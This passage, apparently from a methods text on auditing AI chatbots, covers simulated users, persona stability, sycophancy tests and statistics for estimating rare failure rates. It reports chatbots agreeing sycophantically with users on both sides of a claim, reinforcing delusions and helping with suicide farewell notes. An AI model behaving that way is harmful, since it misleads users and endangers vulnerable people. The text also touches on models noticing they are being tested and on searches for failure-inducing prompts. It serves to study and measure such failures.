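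Each cell needs several conversations to separate $\gamma$ from chance variation. With 50 conversations per cell, the 95% interval is 22 ± 13 points for the main effect of the persona and 36 ± 26 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many conversations.

### Psychiatric profiles in SIM-VAIL

Advice that helps one person can harm another, which is an interaction between the advice and the person. Reassurance may help someone who is worried about having touched a dirty door handle. But if that person has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), the relief can reinforce the habit of seeking reassurance and keep the compulsion going. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, built an audit called SIM-VAIL to look for such patterns.

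The audit paired each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with each of six intentions, such as seeking permission for something risky or treating the chatbot as a close companion. Simulated users with each of the 30 resulting profiles talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations. The audit used Petri, whose judge model scored each reply for concerning behaviour.

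Scores were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with OCD. But scores for users with OCD were also poor when they sought dependence on the chatbot or permission for a risky action, which an average over intentions would have hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was consistently protective across profiles, whereas GPT-4o did worse with psychosis and mania than with OCD. Newer chatbots were generally safer, apart from the Grok models. All nine chatbots have since been superseded.

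Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. The auditor could stop once it judged that the chatbot had violated a policy, and otherwise stopped after ten turns. Later turns therefore come disproportionately from conversations in which it had not yet found a violation, so the true increase may be larger. As in other Petri audits, the scores don't estimate how often real patients would encounter these failures.

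Two different judge models graded consistently, with a correlation of 0.9 between their scores, and the study's later version in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), includes a validation study with clinicians. But even if the grading is good, the simulated patients may not write like real ones.

### Personas as a sample or as cases of interest

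The five vulnerabilities in SIM-VAIL are fixed cases of interest. A clinician wants to know how chatbots treat people with psychosis in particular, and adding a sixth condition wouldn't change that answer. Personas are a sample if each one stands in for other people the researcher could have drawn from the same population. With $k$ sampled personas and $m$ conversations for each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

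$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{km}$$

where $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance of the true rate between personas and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between conversations with one persona. For fixed cases, the first term disappears. For a sample, no number of conversations removes it. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, five personas leave a standard error of about 9 points even with a million conversations each, while 50 personas reduce it to about 3.

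In their role-playing study, Zhu and colleagues ran the experiment with rewritten histories and also trained five simulated users, each on one volunteer's messages. There were 16 models, each playing ten characters, and every simulated user had two conversations with each model in each role. A grader then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how satisfied the matching volunteer would have been.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest average over the five users, 0.06 points above GPT-5.4. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the per-user differences, runs from −0.03 to 0.14, so even if the five had been chosen at random, the results wouldn't establish which of the two models users in general would prefer. The interactions between user and model were larger, with Qwen3-Max ranking first for one user and thirteenth for another. But when Zhu and colleagues tested the grader on pairs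 of replies to which the first of these volunteers had given different ratings, it ordered only 54% of the pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. It ordered 74% correctly for the second volunteer, so Qwen3-Max's thirteenth place is more credible than its first place.

### Users who argue opposite sides

A model that favours legal abortion and a model that agrees with everyone will both agree with a user who favours legal abortion. To distinguish them, a researcher needs another user who argues the opposite. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues built their test, llm-bias-bench, around this comparison (*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, 2026).

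The test has 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese about politics, science, philosophy and economics. For each claim, Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who agrees, one who disagrees and one who is undecided. Each user has two five-turn conversations with the model under test. In the first, the user presses the model for its opinion, and in the second, the user debates the claim without asking what the model thinks. A judge model classifies the last reply in each conversation as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing, staying neutral or refusing.

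The three verdicts together determine the label for each claim. A model that gives all three users the same verdict, for or against the claim, has a position. One that sides with both the supporter and the opponent is sycophantic, and one that opposes both is contrarian. Other combinations get labels such as "neutral" or "inconsistent".

Across 13 models, the median share of claims labelled sycophantic was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. The ratio of these medians is 1.6, although the paper describes the increase as two- to threefold. Llama 4 Maverick's share rose from 34% to 95%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's went from 5% to 8%.

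Part of the rise may come from how debates are graded. The judge checks whether the model conceded the user's arguments, because the model rarely states an opinion unprompted. Someone can concede an argument and still reject its conclusion, so a concession may be weaker evidence of agreement than an answer to a direct question.

The label for any single claim is also unreliable, because each combination ran only once. When Nogueira and colleagues repeated 148 conversations with identical settings, 79% received the same verdict. If each user's verdict repeated independently at that rate, all three would repeat for only about half of the claims. The overall result is more reliable, because a model that took sides at random would be contrarian as often as sycophantic, but in the debates neutral and contrarian labels together made up at most 5% for every model except Haiku.

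### Chatbots that take on the user's traits

A user's manner, like their opinions, may affect a model. In *Chameleon LLMs* (Xing, Niu and Srivastava, 2025), seven chatbots each had 1,000 conversations with a simulated user. GPT-4o mini played the user, with one of 100 exaggerated personalities, such as "Chronically Cynical", in one of 50 situations, such as asking for a refund. The chatbot was assigned a helper's role but no personality. Both took a 50-item personality questionnaire before the conversation and again afterwards with the dialogue in context.

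The chatbots' trait scores tended to move towards the user's. The correlation between the user's trait and the change in the chatbot's was 0.38 for agreeableness (about 14% of the variance), 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for extraversion. Chatbots also became more agreeable with emotionally unstable users, so not every shift was imitation. Instructing GPT-4o mini to resist the user's influence made no significant difference.

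These shifts are hard to interpret because the chatbot rates itself on the questionnaire. After reading twenty cheerful messages, it may rate itself as more cheerful because the transcript is cheerful, yet respond no differently to the next user request. Xing and colleagues give examples in which the chatbot's tone did change, but their correlations are based on the self-ratings.

They also had GPT-4o mini read 600 real conversations from WildChat as if it had taken part in them. The user's traits and the model's were again correlated, with a coefficient of 0.38 for extraversion. However, GPT-4o mini both inferred the user's personality and answered the questionnaire from the same transcript, so a lively transcript could raise both scores even if the user had no influence on the chatbot. The scores also varied less than in the simulations. The standard deviation of the shift in emotional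 stability was 1.8 points instead of 5.5, as one would expect if real users are less extreme than the simulated ones. The simulated personalities were drawn at random, but from a list full of extremes.

### Characters that hold and characters that fade

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to an assigned character. They gave seven models a description of a person with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, using three wordings, and also ran the models with no description. Each model wrote about a typical workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven also rated the accounts without seeing the descriptions.

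Across 3,473 conversations, the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 89.5% in the observers' ratings. The analysis treated the personas as fixed cases and the models and wordings as samples. Differences between models accounted for at most 2.6% of the variance, and differences between wordings for less than 1%. About 7% was variation between conversations with the same settings.

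The persona's 92.3% share of the variance depends heavily on how different the chosen personas were. Average questionnaire scores were 1.2 for the low persona, 18.5 for the moderate one and 29.0 for the high one, compared with 14.7 for no persona. If the same data were limited to the moderate and no-persona conditions, in equal numbers, the persona would explain about 17% of the variance. The large share shows that models can tell "low" from "high" and act accordingly. It can't be compared with the share of variance that personality explains in people, because nobody tells people which score to aim for.

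A second experiment followed the personas through 18 turns with a neutral conversation partner. The questionnaire scores hardly changed, but the observers' average rating of the high persona fell from 17.5 at turn 6 to 14.0 at turn 18. A model can keep answering the questionnaire correctly because the persona description is still in its instructions, even as its writing shows less of the character. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may also have moved away from situations where symptoms show, and that the raters may judge longer texts differently.

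Luz de Araujo and colleagues found fading over much longer dialogues. Their eight characters each had dialogues of more than 100 exchanges, made up of either interview questions about the character or ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. The team cut each dialogue at ten points, added test questions and compared the answers with those of the same model without a character. They generated all replies at temperature 0.

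In both kinds of dialogue, the models kept to their assigned characters less as the conversation went on, and the decline was faster when users made ordinary requests. The replies became more like the model's usual ones, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41% by the end. Refusals of harmful requests also rose towards the usual level. Larger models kept to their characters better. The dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, so the last measurements describe conversations that few users have.

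### Why the results seem to conflict

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *Stable Personas* in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They used a test called PERSIST to collect more than 2 million questionnaire responses from 25 open models. In the main experiment, they asked the same questions in 250 random orders, one at a time in a single conversation. Even for models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the answers had standard deviations above 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

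The two studies found similar amounts of variation but describe it differently. A standard deviation of 0.3 is 7.5% of the distance from 1 to 5. In *Stable Personas*, the high persona's questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, which is 7.2% of a 36-point scale. The comparison is rough because the first figure describes single answers and the second describes a total over 12 questions. A model would produce a standard deviation of 0.3 on a single answer by choosing 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the other.

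The studies also varied different things.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | The run, with the persona fixed | Questionnaire and observers' ratings | Little scatter compared with the gaps between personas |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | The length of the dialogue | Similarity to the character | Gradual return to usual behaviour |
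| Tosato and colleagues | The order of questions | Single questionnaire answers | Answers change with the order |
| Xing and colleagues | The user's personality | Change in questionnaire scores | Movement towards the user's traits |

The same model could produce all of these results. *Stable Personas* used a conversation partner instructed not to influence the speaker, which removed the pressure that *Chameleon LLMs* was designed to measure. Most experiments in PERSIST ran at temperature 0, so the variation comes mainly from differences between histories and little of it from sampling. Reordering the questions changes which questions and answers the model has already seen.

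Calling a model "consistent" requires a comparison. Including the earlier questions and answers made small models' responses more variable and large models' responses less variable, though only four models had 50 billion parameters or more. The Buddhist monk persona reduced variability, while a schizophrenia persona increased it. The data support the claim that a single questionnaire in a single order gives an unreliable score, which is narrower than Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. Under whole trait theory, much of this variability would be part of the trait.

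### Whether simulated users resemble people

A simulated user is a measuring instrument, and it can be biased. If $Y=1$ when a conversation ends in the behaviour, the bias is

$$B = P_{\text{sim}}(Y=1) - P_{\text{real}}(Y=1)$$

where the first probability applies to conversations with simulated users and the second to conversations with the people they represent. Measuring $B$ requires real conversations with the model under test, so researchers usually check something easier, such as whether the messages look human.

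Zhu and colleagues took real conversations kept out of the training data. Wherever the volunteer had written a message, the simulator wrote one too, and a judge model had to pick the human's. If the judge couldn't tell the two apart, it would pick the simulator's message 50% of the time.

| Simulated user | Judge took its message for the human's |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, prompted to play a user | 18.0% |
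| DeepSeek V4 Flash, also given a profile of the person | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained on that person's messages | 56.1% |

Prompted models tend to write polished, literary messages, which reveal that a model wrote them. Training on about 800 messages per person largely fixed this. Prompting and training were tested on different models, so the difference in results may not be due to the method alone, but the untrained Qwen model did far worse than either approach.

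A rate above 50% is also a flaw, because it means the judge can still tell the simulator and the person apart to some extent, even though it mislabels them. For one volunteer, the judge mistook the trained simulator for the person 68% of the time, perhaps because the simulator wrote more typical messages than the person did. The judges were language models, so people might notice different things.

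The test also covers only one message at a time after a genuine history, whereas in the evaluation the simulator continues from its own earlier messages, so small oddities could accumulate. All five volunteers had talked only to DeepSeek V4 Flash, so their reactions to the other 15 models are extrapolated. A simulator could also pass the test and still produce a biased rate, for example by giving up on a bad idea slightly too easily, and one with an obvious style could fail the test even if $B$ is zero.

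Swapping the model that simulates the user is a direct way to test whether the choice of simulator matters. Nogueira and colleagues ran 300 combinations of claim, user and model with eight different models playing the user. Any two of them led to the same verdict about 73% of the time, not far below the 79% for exact reruns. The choice of simulator mattered more when the model under test already had an opinion. Playing the user, Claude Opus 4.6 argued it out of its position in 71% of conversations, compared with 59% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A sycophancy rate measured with a frontier model as the user may therefore be too high for users who argue less skilfully. Swapping simulators also can't reveal a fault that they all share, such as being too patient.

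Data from real users can correct some of these faults. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic.

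Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Many replies supplied what the user had asked for while also urging them to seek help. Transluce measured 14 behaviours, so it could detect this combination, which a single safety mark for each reply would miss.

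Sharing patterns protects users' privacy, but outsiders must rely on summaries from the companies whose models are being tested. Simulated users could also match how often each pattern occurs and still combine the patterns in ways real people don't. The companies could check for this without releasing any chats by running the simulated users against a model already in service and comparing the rate of each behaviour with the rate in real conversations with similar users. The difference would be a direct estimate of $B$ for that model.

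## Dividing the budget and calculating the uncertainty

A researcher with a budget of 1,000 replies could sample one from each of 1,000 histories, or 100 from each of ten. Both designs estimate the same average rate, but the first can be several times more precise. The size of the gain depends on how widely the chance of the behaviour varies between histories.

### More histories or more branches

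Suppose a researcher draws $n$ histories at random and generates $m$ branches from each. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of history $i$'s branches that show the behaviour. This share varies for two reasons. The true rate $r(h)$ differs between histories, with variance $\sigma_B^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r(h))$. Chance in the branches adds $r(h)(1-r(h))/m$, which averages $\sigma_W^2/m$, where $\sigma_W^2 = E[r(h)(1-r(h))]$. The estimate $\hat\mu$ is the average of $n$ independent shares, so its variance, like the one for sampled personas, has a first term that extra branches can't shrink:

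$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm}$$

For a behaviour with an average rate of 10%, the two variances add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If half of that lies between histories, both are 0.045, and 1,000 replies give these results:

| Design | First term | Second term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 histories, 1 branch each | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.9 points |
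| 50 histories, 20 branches each | 0.000900 | 0.000045 | 3.1 points |
| 10 histories, 100 branches each | 0.004500 | 0.000045 | 6.7 points |

The share of the variance that lies between histories is the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}$$

It is also the correlation between two branches of the same history. Here it is 0.5; for models A and B it would be 0 and 1. The design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, is how many times larger the variance is with branching than with the same number of replies from separate histories. With 20 branches per history it is 10.5, so 1,000 replies from 50 histories give about the same precision as 95 independent replies. With 100 branches per history it is 50.5, so 1,000 replies from 10 histories give about the same precision as 20.

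Branching can still be the better use of money when new histories are expensive. If a history costs $c_H$ and each branch costs $c_B$, a budget $C$ buys $n = C/(c_H + m c_B)$ histories, and the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{m}\right)(c_H + m c_B)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best number of branches:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_H}{c_B}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

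If a history costs 20 times as much as a branch and the two variances are equal, $m^* = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, and four or five branches per history work equally well. Two or ten branches would need a budget only 10% larger for the same precision, while one or twenty would need 40% more. When the histories are free, as they nearly are for a company replaying its own logs, one branch per history is best for estimating the average.

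The formula needs values for $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_W^2$. With one branch per history, the total variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$ however it divides, as with models A and B, so a pilot needs at least two. The researcher can then subtract the part that chance explains from $s^2$, the variance of the observed shares:

$$\hat\sigma_B^2 = s^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{m-1}$$

Suppose a pilot takes two branches from each of 200 histories. Both branches show the behaviour in 11 histories, one does in 18 and neither does in 171. The average rate is 10% and $s^2$ is 0.068. Each mixed pair contributes 0.25 to the sum, so the correction is 18 × 0.25/200 = 0.0225. Subtracting it from $s^2$ leaves an estimated variance of 0.045 between histories. A researcher who mainly wants the average could take one branch from most histories and a second from a random subset, which is enough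 to estimate how much of the variance is between histories and how much is within them.

### Counting tokens

The models process much more text than the transcript contains, because the model under test and the simulated user both reread the conversation at every turn. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with a 100-token user message and a 300-token reply, so the transcript is 4,000 tokens long. The simulated user also has 500 tokens of instructions, and the grader has 1,000. The grader reads the finished conversation once and writes a 200-token verdict.

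| | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 19,000 | 3,000 |
| Simulated user | 23,000 | 1,000 |
| Grader | 5,000 | 200 |
| Total | 47,000 | 4,200 |

Grading every reply separately would raise the grader's input from 5,000 to 32,000 tokens. If the model under test wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, the total output would more than triple.

Caching can cut the cost of rereading. The service stores its calculations for the beginning of a request, reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text, and usually charges less for the reused part. The model can still draw a new reply for each branch, which it couldn't if the service reused stored replies.

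Prices vary by provider and change often, so the table uses round numbers. It assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an ordinary input token, that a reused input token costs a tenth as much as an ordinary one, and that all three models have the same prices. The table shows the cost of generating and grading 20 replies to the tenth user message, as a multiple of the price of one ordinary input token.

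| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the history (3,700 tokens) | 74,000 | 10,730 |
| Model writes the replies | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Grader reads the conversations | 100,000 | 19,630 |
| Grader writes the verdicts | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 224,000 | 80,360 |

Caching saves 64% here, and more than half of the saving comes from the grader. To get it, the researcher has to put the grading instructions and the shared history first and the new reply last, and the first request must finish before the others start. Any charge for storage would reduce the saving, and editing an early turn loses the discount on everything after the edit.

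Caching also changes the best number of branches per history. At these prices, a new ten-turn history costs about five times as much as a graded branch without caching and about nine times as much with it. If the two variances are equal, the best number rises from two to three.

### Intervals for averages and small counts

The interval for the edited congratulations in the café example treated every branch as independent. That was correct for one opening message, but an interval for an average over many histories has to allow for the similarity of branches from the same history. A bootstrap does this by resampling whole histories:

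1. Draw $n$ histories from the $n$ in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every branch of each history drawn, and calculate the average rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

In the design with 50 histories and 20 branches, resampling individual replies would give a standard error of about 0.9 points instead of 3.1, making the interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Even resampling whole histories is unreliable when there are few of them. With ten histories, the bootstrap interval is typically almost a fifth too narrow. If several histories come from one person, the researcher should resample people. The 589 histories in *DelusionEval* came from 18 people, so an interval meant to cover other users would be based on a sample of 18.

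The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for small counts. Two bad replies in 1,000 give 0.2% ± 0.28%, which includes negative rates. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes rates at which a count this high or this low would be unlikely. For 2 in 1,000, it runs from 0.02% to 0.72%.

After zero events in $N$ independent replies, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a sample would contain no events 5% of the time:

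$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Zero occurrences in 1,000 samples are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. Williams and colleagues print the sample size beside each rate, which readers need in order to interpret a zero. For example, none of GPT-5.2's reasoning on a set of 360 question-answering tests mentioned being tested for alignment. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.83%, which is 46 times the 0.018% they measured in real conversations.

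If the 1,000 replies came from 50 histories, the limit could be as high as 5.8%, because a model like B, which always or never misbehaves after a given history, has in effect been tested only 50 times. With zero events, we can't tell whether the model is like B, so it is safer to use the number of histories as $N$.

Williams and colleagues use $(K+\frac12)/(N+1)$ as the point estimate for $K$ events in $N$ replies. This lets them calculate the ratio between a forecast and an outcome even when one of the counts is zero. The point estimate doesn't replace the upper limit. For zero events in 200,000 replies, the estimate is 0.25 per 100,000, while the upper limit is 1.5 per 100,000.

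They also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for their audit to find it. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each kind could have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. To meet that limit, a kind must be expected to appear about 20 times, which is a rate of 0.00286%. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, but this rules out new kinds above that rate only if the audit does catch any kind that appears at least ten times.

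### When most of the flags are false

Let $p$ be the true rate, $s$ the share of bad replies that the grader flags, and $f$ the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. The observed rate $q$ and the corrected one are

$$q = sp + f(1-p) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose 0.5% of replies are bad, and the grader flags 90% of these and 1% of the good ones. It will flag 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.445% of all replies, nearly three times the true rate. The correction gives (1.445% − 1%)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.5%, which is the true rate.

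False alarms also make changes in the true rate harder to see. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the flagged share would rise by only 31%, from 1.445% to 1.89%.

For rare behaviours, the correction requires a very precise estimate of $f$. If people checked 1,000 good replies and found the grader had flagged ten, the 95% interval for $f$ would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The lower end gives a corrected rate of about 1.1%, and the upper end gives a negative rate.

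Reading a sample of the flagged replies is usually more informative. In this example, 31% of them would be truly bad. If people read 200 and confirmed 62, the bad replies among those flagged would make up an estimated 0.45% of all replies, give or take 0.09 points. They should also read some unflagged replies to look for misses, although even if they found none in 1,000, the true rate could still be up to 0.3 points higher. Their labels will also contain mistakes.

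A grader's mistakes also tend to repeat across the branches of one history. If the grader misreads a joke in the user's message, it may flag all 20 replies, and the history would then appear to trigger the behaviour reliably. Before concluding that a model resembles B, the researcher should read the branches from the histories with the highest rates.

### Variance from graders and wording

Two reasonable graders can disagree about how common a behaviour is, and more conversations won't settle it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the uncertainty of an average score among the test items, the wording of the prompt, the temperature, the model that judges, reruns, and combinations of these. The simplest addition to the formula for the variance of $\hat\mu$ is a term for the graders:

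$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}$$

Here $J$ is the number of graders that score every reply, and $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance between the average rates that different graders would report. If those rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, using one grader raises the standard error of the best design in the first table from 0.9 to 2.2 points, and sampling more histories cannot reduce it below 2 points.

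Messing applied the full version to a safety test in which three judges scored 141 replies from four models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, disagreement over particular replies for another 16.7%, and reruns for less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

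Moving from one judge and one prompt wording to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls. Using five wordings and eight reruns with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many calls as the original design. These percentages depend on which judges were on the panel, and three judges are too few to estimate the variance among judges in general. Still, reruns help so much less that adding a second judge looks like a better use of the budget than adding a second run.

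In an analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, intervals based on one judge and one wording became less reliable as data accumulated. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the target, which was the panel's average. This test therefore measures agreement with the panel, not accuracy. But averaging over judges and wordings also raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

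Many published intervals leave out even more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, the leaderboard's intervals reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. They separate 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but none after Messing included variation between tasks and between the programs that connect each model to its tools. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower limits on the uncertainty.

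Averaging over graders improves rankings more than rates. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as optimism and political risk. Differences between the calls accounted for 34% of the variation in scores, and consistent differences between the models accounted for 33%. The average of all seven models ranked the calls reliably on ten measures, but its score levels were reliable on only five. A behaviour's rate is a level, so estimating it requires human labels even when several graders agree on which model behaves worse.

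More precise instructions may not help. The models' scores agreed least on a measure whose instructions specified exactly which kinds of words to count, perhaps because language models are bad at counting.

### Weighting the sample towards failures

A researcher can measure a behaviour that appears once in a million replies by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their forecasts, which can't otherwise detect a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

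Suppose 1% of histories mention self-harm, and the model fails after 2% of these and 0.001% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 21 per 100,000. An estimate from a random sample of 10,000 histories, with one reply each, has a standard error of 14 per 100,000. If the researcher instead takes half the sample from each group, histories that mention self-harm are 50 times too common and the others are about half as common as they should be. To correct for this, the researcher weights each reply by its group's true share divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for the first group and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for the second. The standard error falls to 5 per 100,000. This works with any model because the weights depend only on how the researcher chose the histories.

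For rare replies to a single history, the researcher can sample from an altered model that fails more often. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives reply $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the altered one does, and $X(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ replies by the altered model is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,X(x_i)$$

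Suppose the altered model fails in 50 of 500 replies and is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce each of those 50 replies. Each failure counts as 0.001, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models by adding a direction associated with unsafe answers to the models' internal activity. They kept each altered model close to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. On harmful requests to five small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary resampling, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000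 from 500 replies.

They also show how much sampling a single reply can miss. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 requests. With 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if none were harmful. But the grader used for Llama flagged at least one reply from Olmo 3 7B for only 17.9% of requests, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's replies. Most of the increase for Llama is therefore probably real.

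An innocent rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a very precise estimate for one history can be far from the average over many histories.

The weights become unstable in long replies because each is a product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differed by just 2% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 300-token reply would be off by a factor of 380. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, monitor this with the effective sample size:

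$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i)$. If 499 replies have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 500 replies are worth only 34. A high value is no guarantee, because it reflects only the weights in the sample. If the altered model almost never produces one common kind of failure, the weights may look stable while the estimate is far too low.

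Yang and colleagues retrain the model to fail more often, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. Unlike the method of Angell's team, this doesn't require examples of the failure. They tested it on events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of particular tokens, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples on GPT-2 typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of runs, which is useful when no other estimate is available. But both models they tested were small, and nobody has shown that the weights given to replies would stay stable over a ten-turn conversation. Calculating those weights also requires token probabilities from both the original and retrained models, which rules out many commercial services.

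*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common ones, using only prompts and replies. To estimate how often a prompt produces an extremely long reply, the method finds the prompts with the longest replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as long, and repeats. If each step keeps the top 10%, and 30% of the prompts exceed the target after three steps, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, such as reply length, so a yes-or-no verdict on deception would not work. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say that the resulting rates are not estimates for real use.

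### A lower bound from Transluce

Transluce's propensity bound, or PRBO, is a guaranteed minimum. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, it limits from below how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language. The simplest bound of this kind uses a second model $q$ that writes only replies showing the behaviour:

$$\log r(h) \;\ge\; E_{x\sim q}\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big]$$

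Suppose the model under test can fail in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a million, so its true failure rate is one in 1,000. If the second model produces only ten of these failures, each equally often, every ratio $p/q$ is 10<sup>−6</sup>/0.1, and the bound is one in 100,000. This is 100 times too low, but apart from sampling error the bound can't be too high. A high bound therefore shows that the model has the tendency after that history, but the true rate could still be high when the bound is low.

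Transluce uses the bound to guide a search for prompts that cause rare failures. Ordinary sampling would give the search almost no failures to learn from, whereas the bound also rewards prompts that only make a failure more likely. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce co-founder Schwettmann acknowledges that the search doesn't show how likely such prompts are in real use.

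### Forecasting the worst of many histories

A test of 1,000 histories may contain none of the worst that a million users will produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how high the per-history rate will climb as the number of histories grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the rate that only one history in $n$ exceeds. They convert each rate to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log r)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

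$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi + b$$

The line means that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one history in 100 has a failure rate above 10<sup>−4</sup>, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10<sup>−3</sup>. Then $-\log Q(n)$ falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in $n$ give 2.25 and 1.69, so the worst of 100,000 histories should have a failure rate of about 10<sup>−1.69</sup>, or 2%.

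In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst rate. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from token probabilities without sampling. When rates come from branches, the researcher should re-estimate the ten highest rates using fresh branches before fitting the line. Jones and colleagues assume that future use will resemble the test. They checked extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude and give no intervals for individual forecasts, so a forecast for a billion conversations would be a guess that the line stays straight.

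### What a report must state

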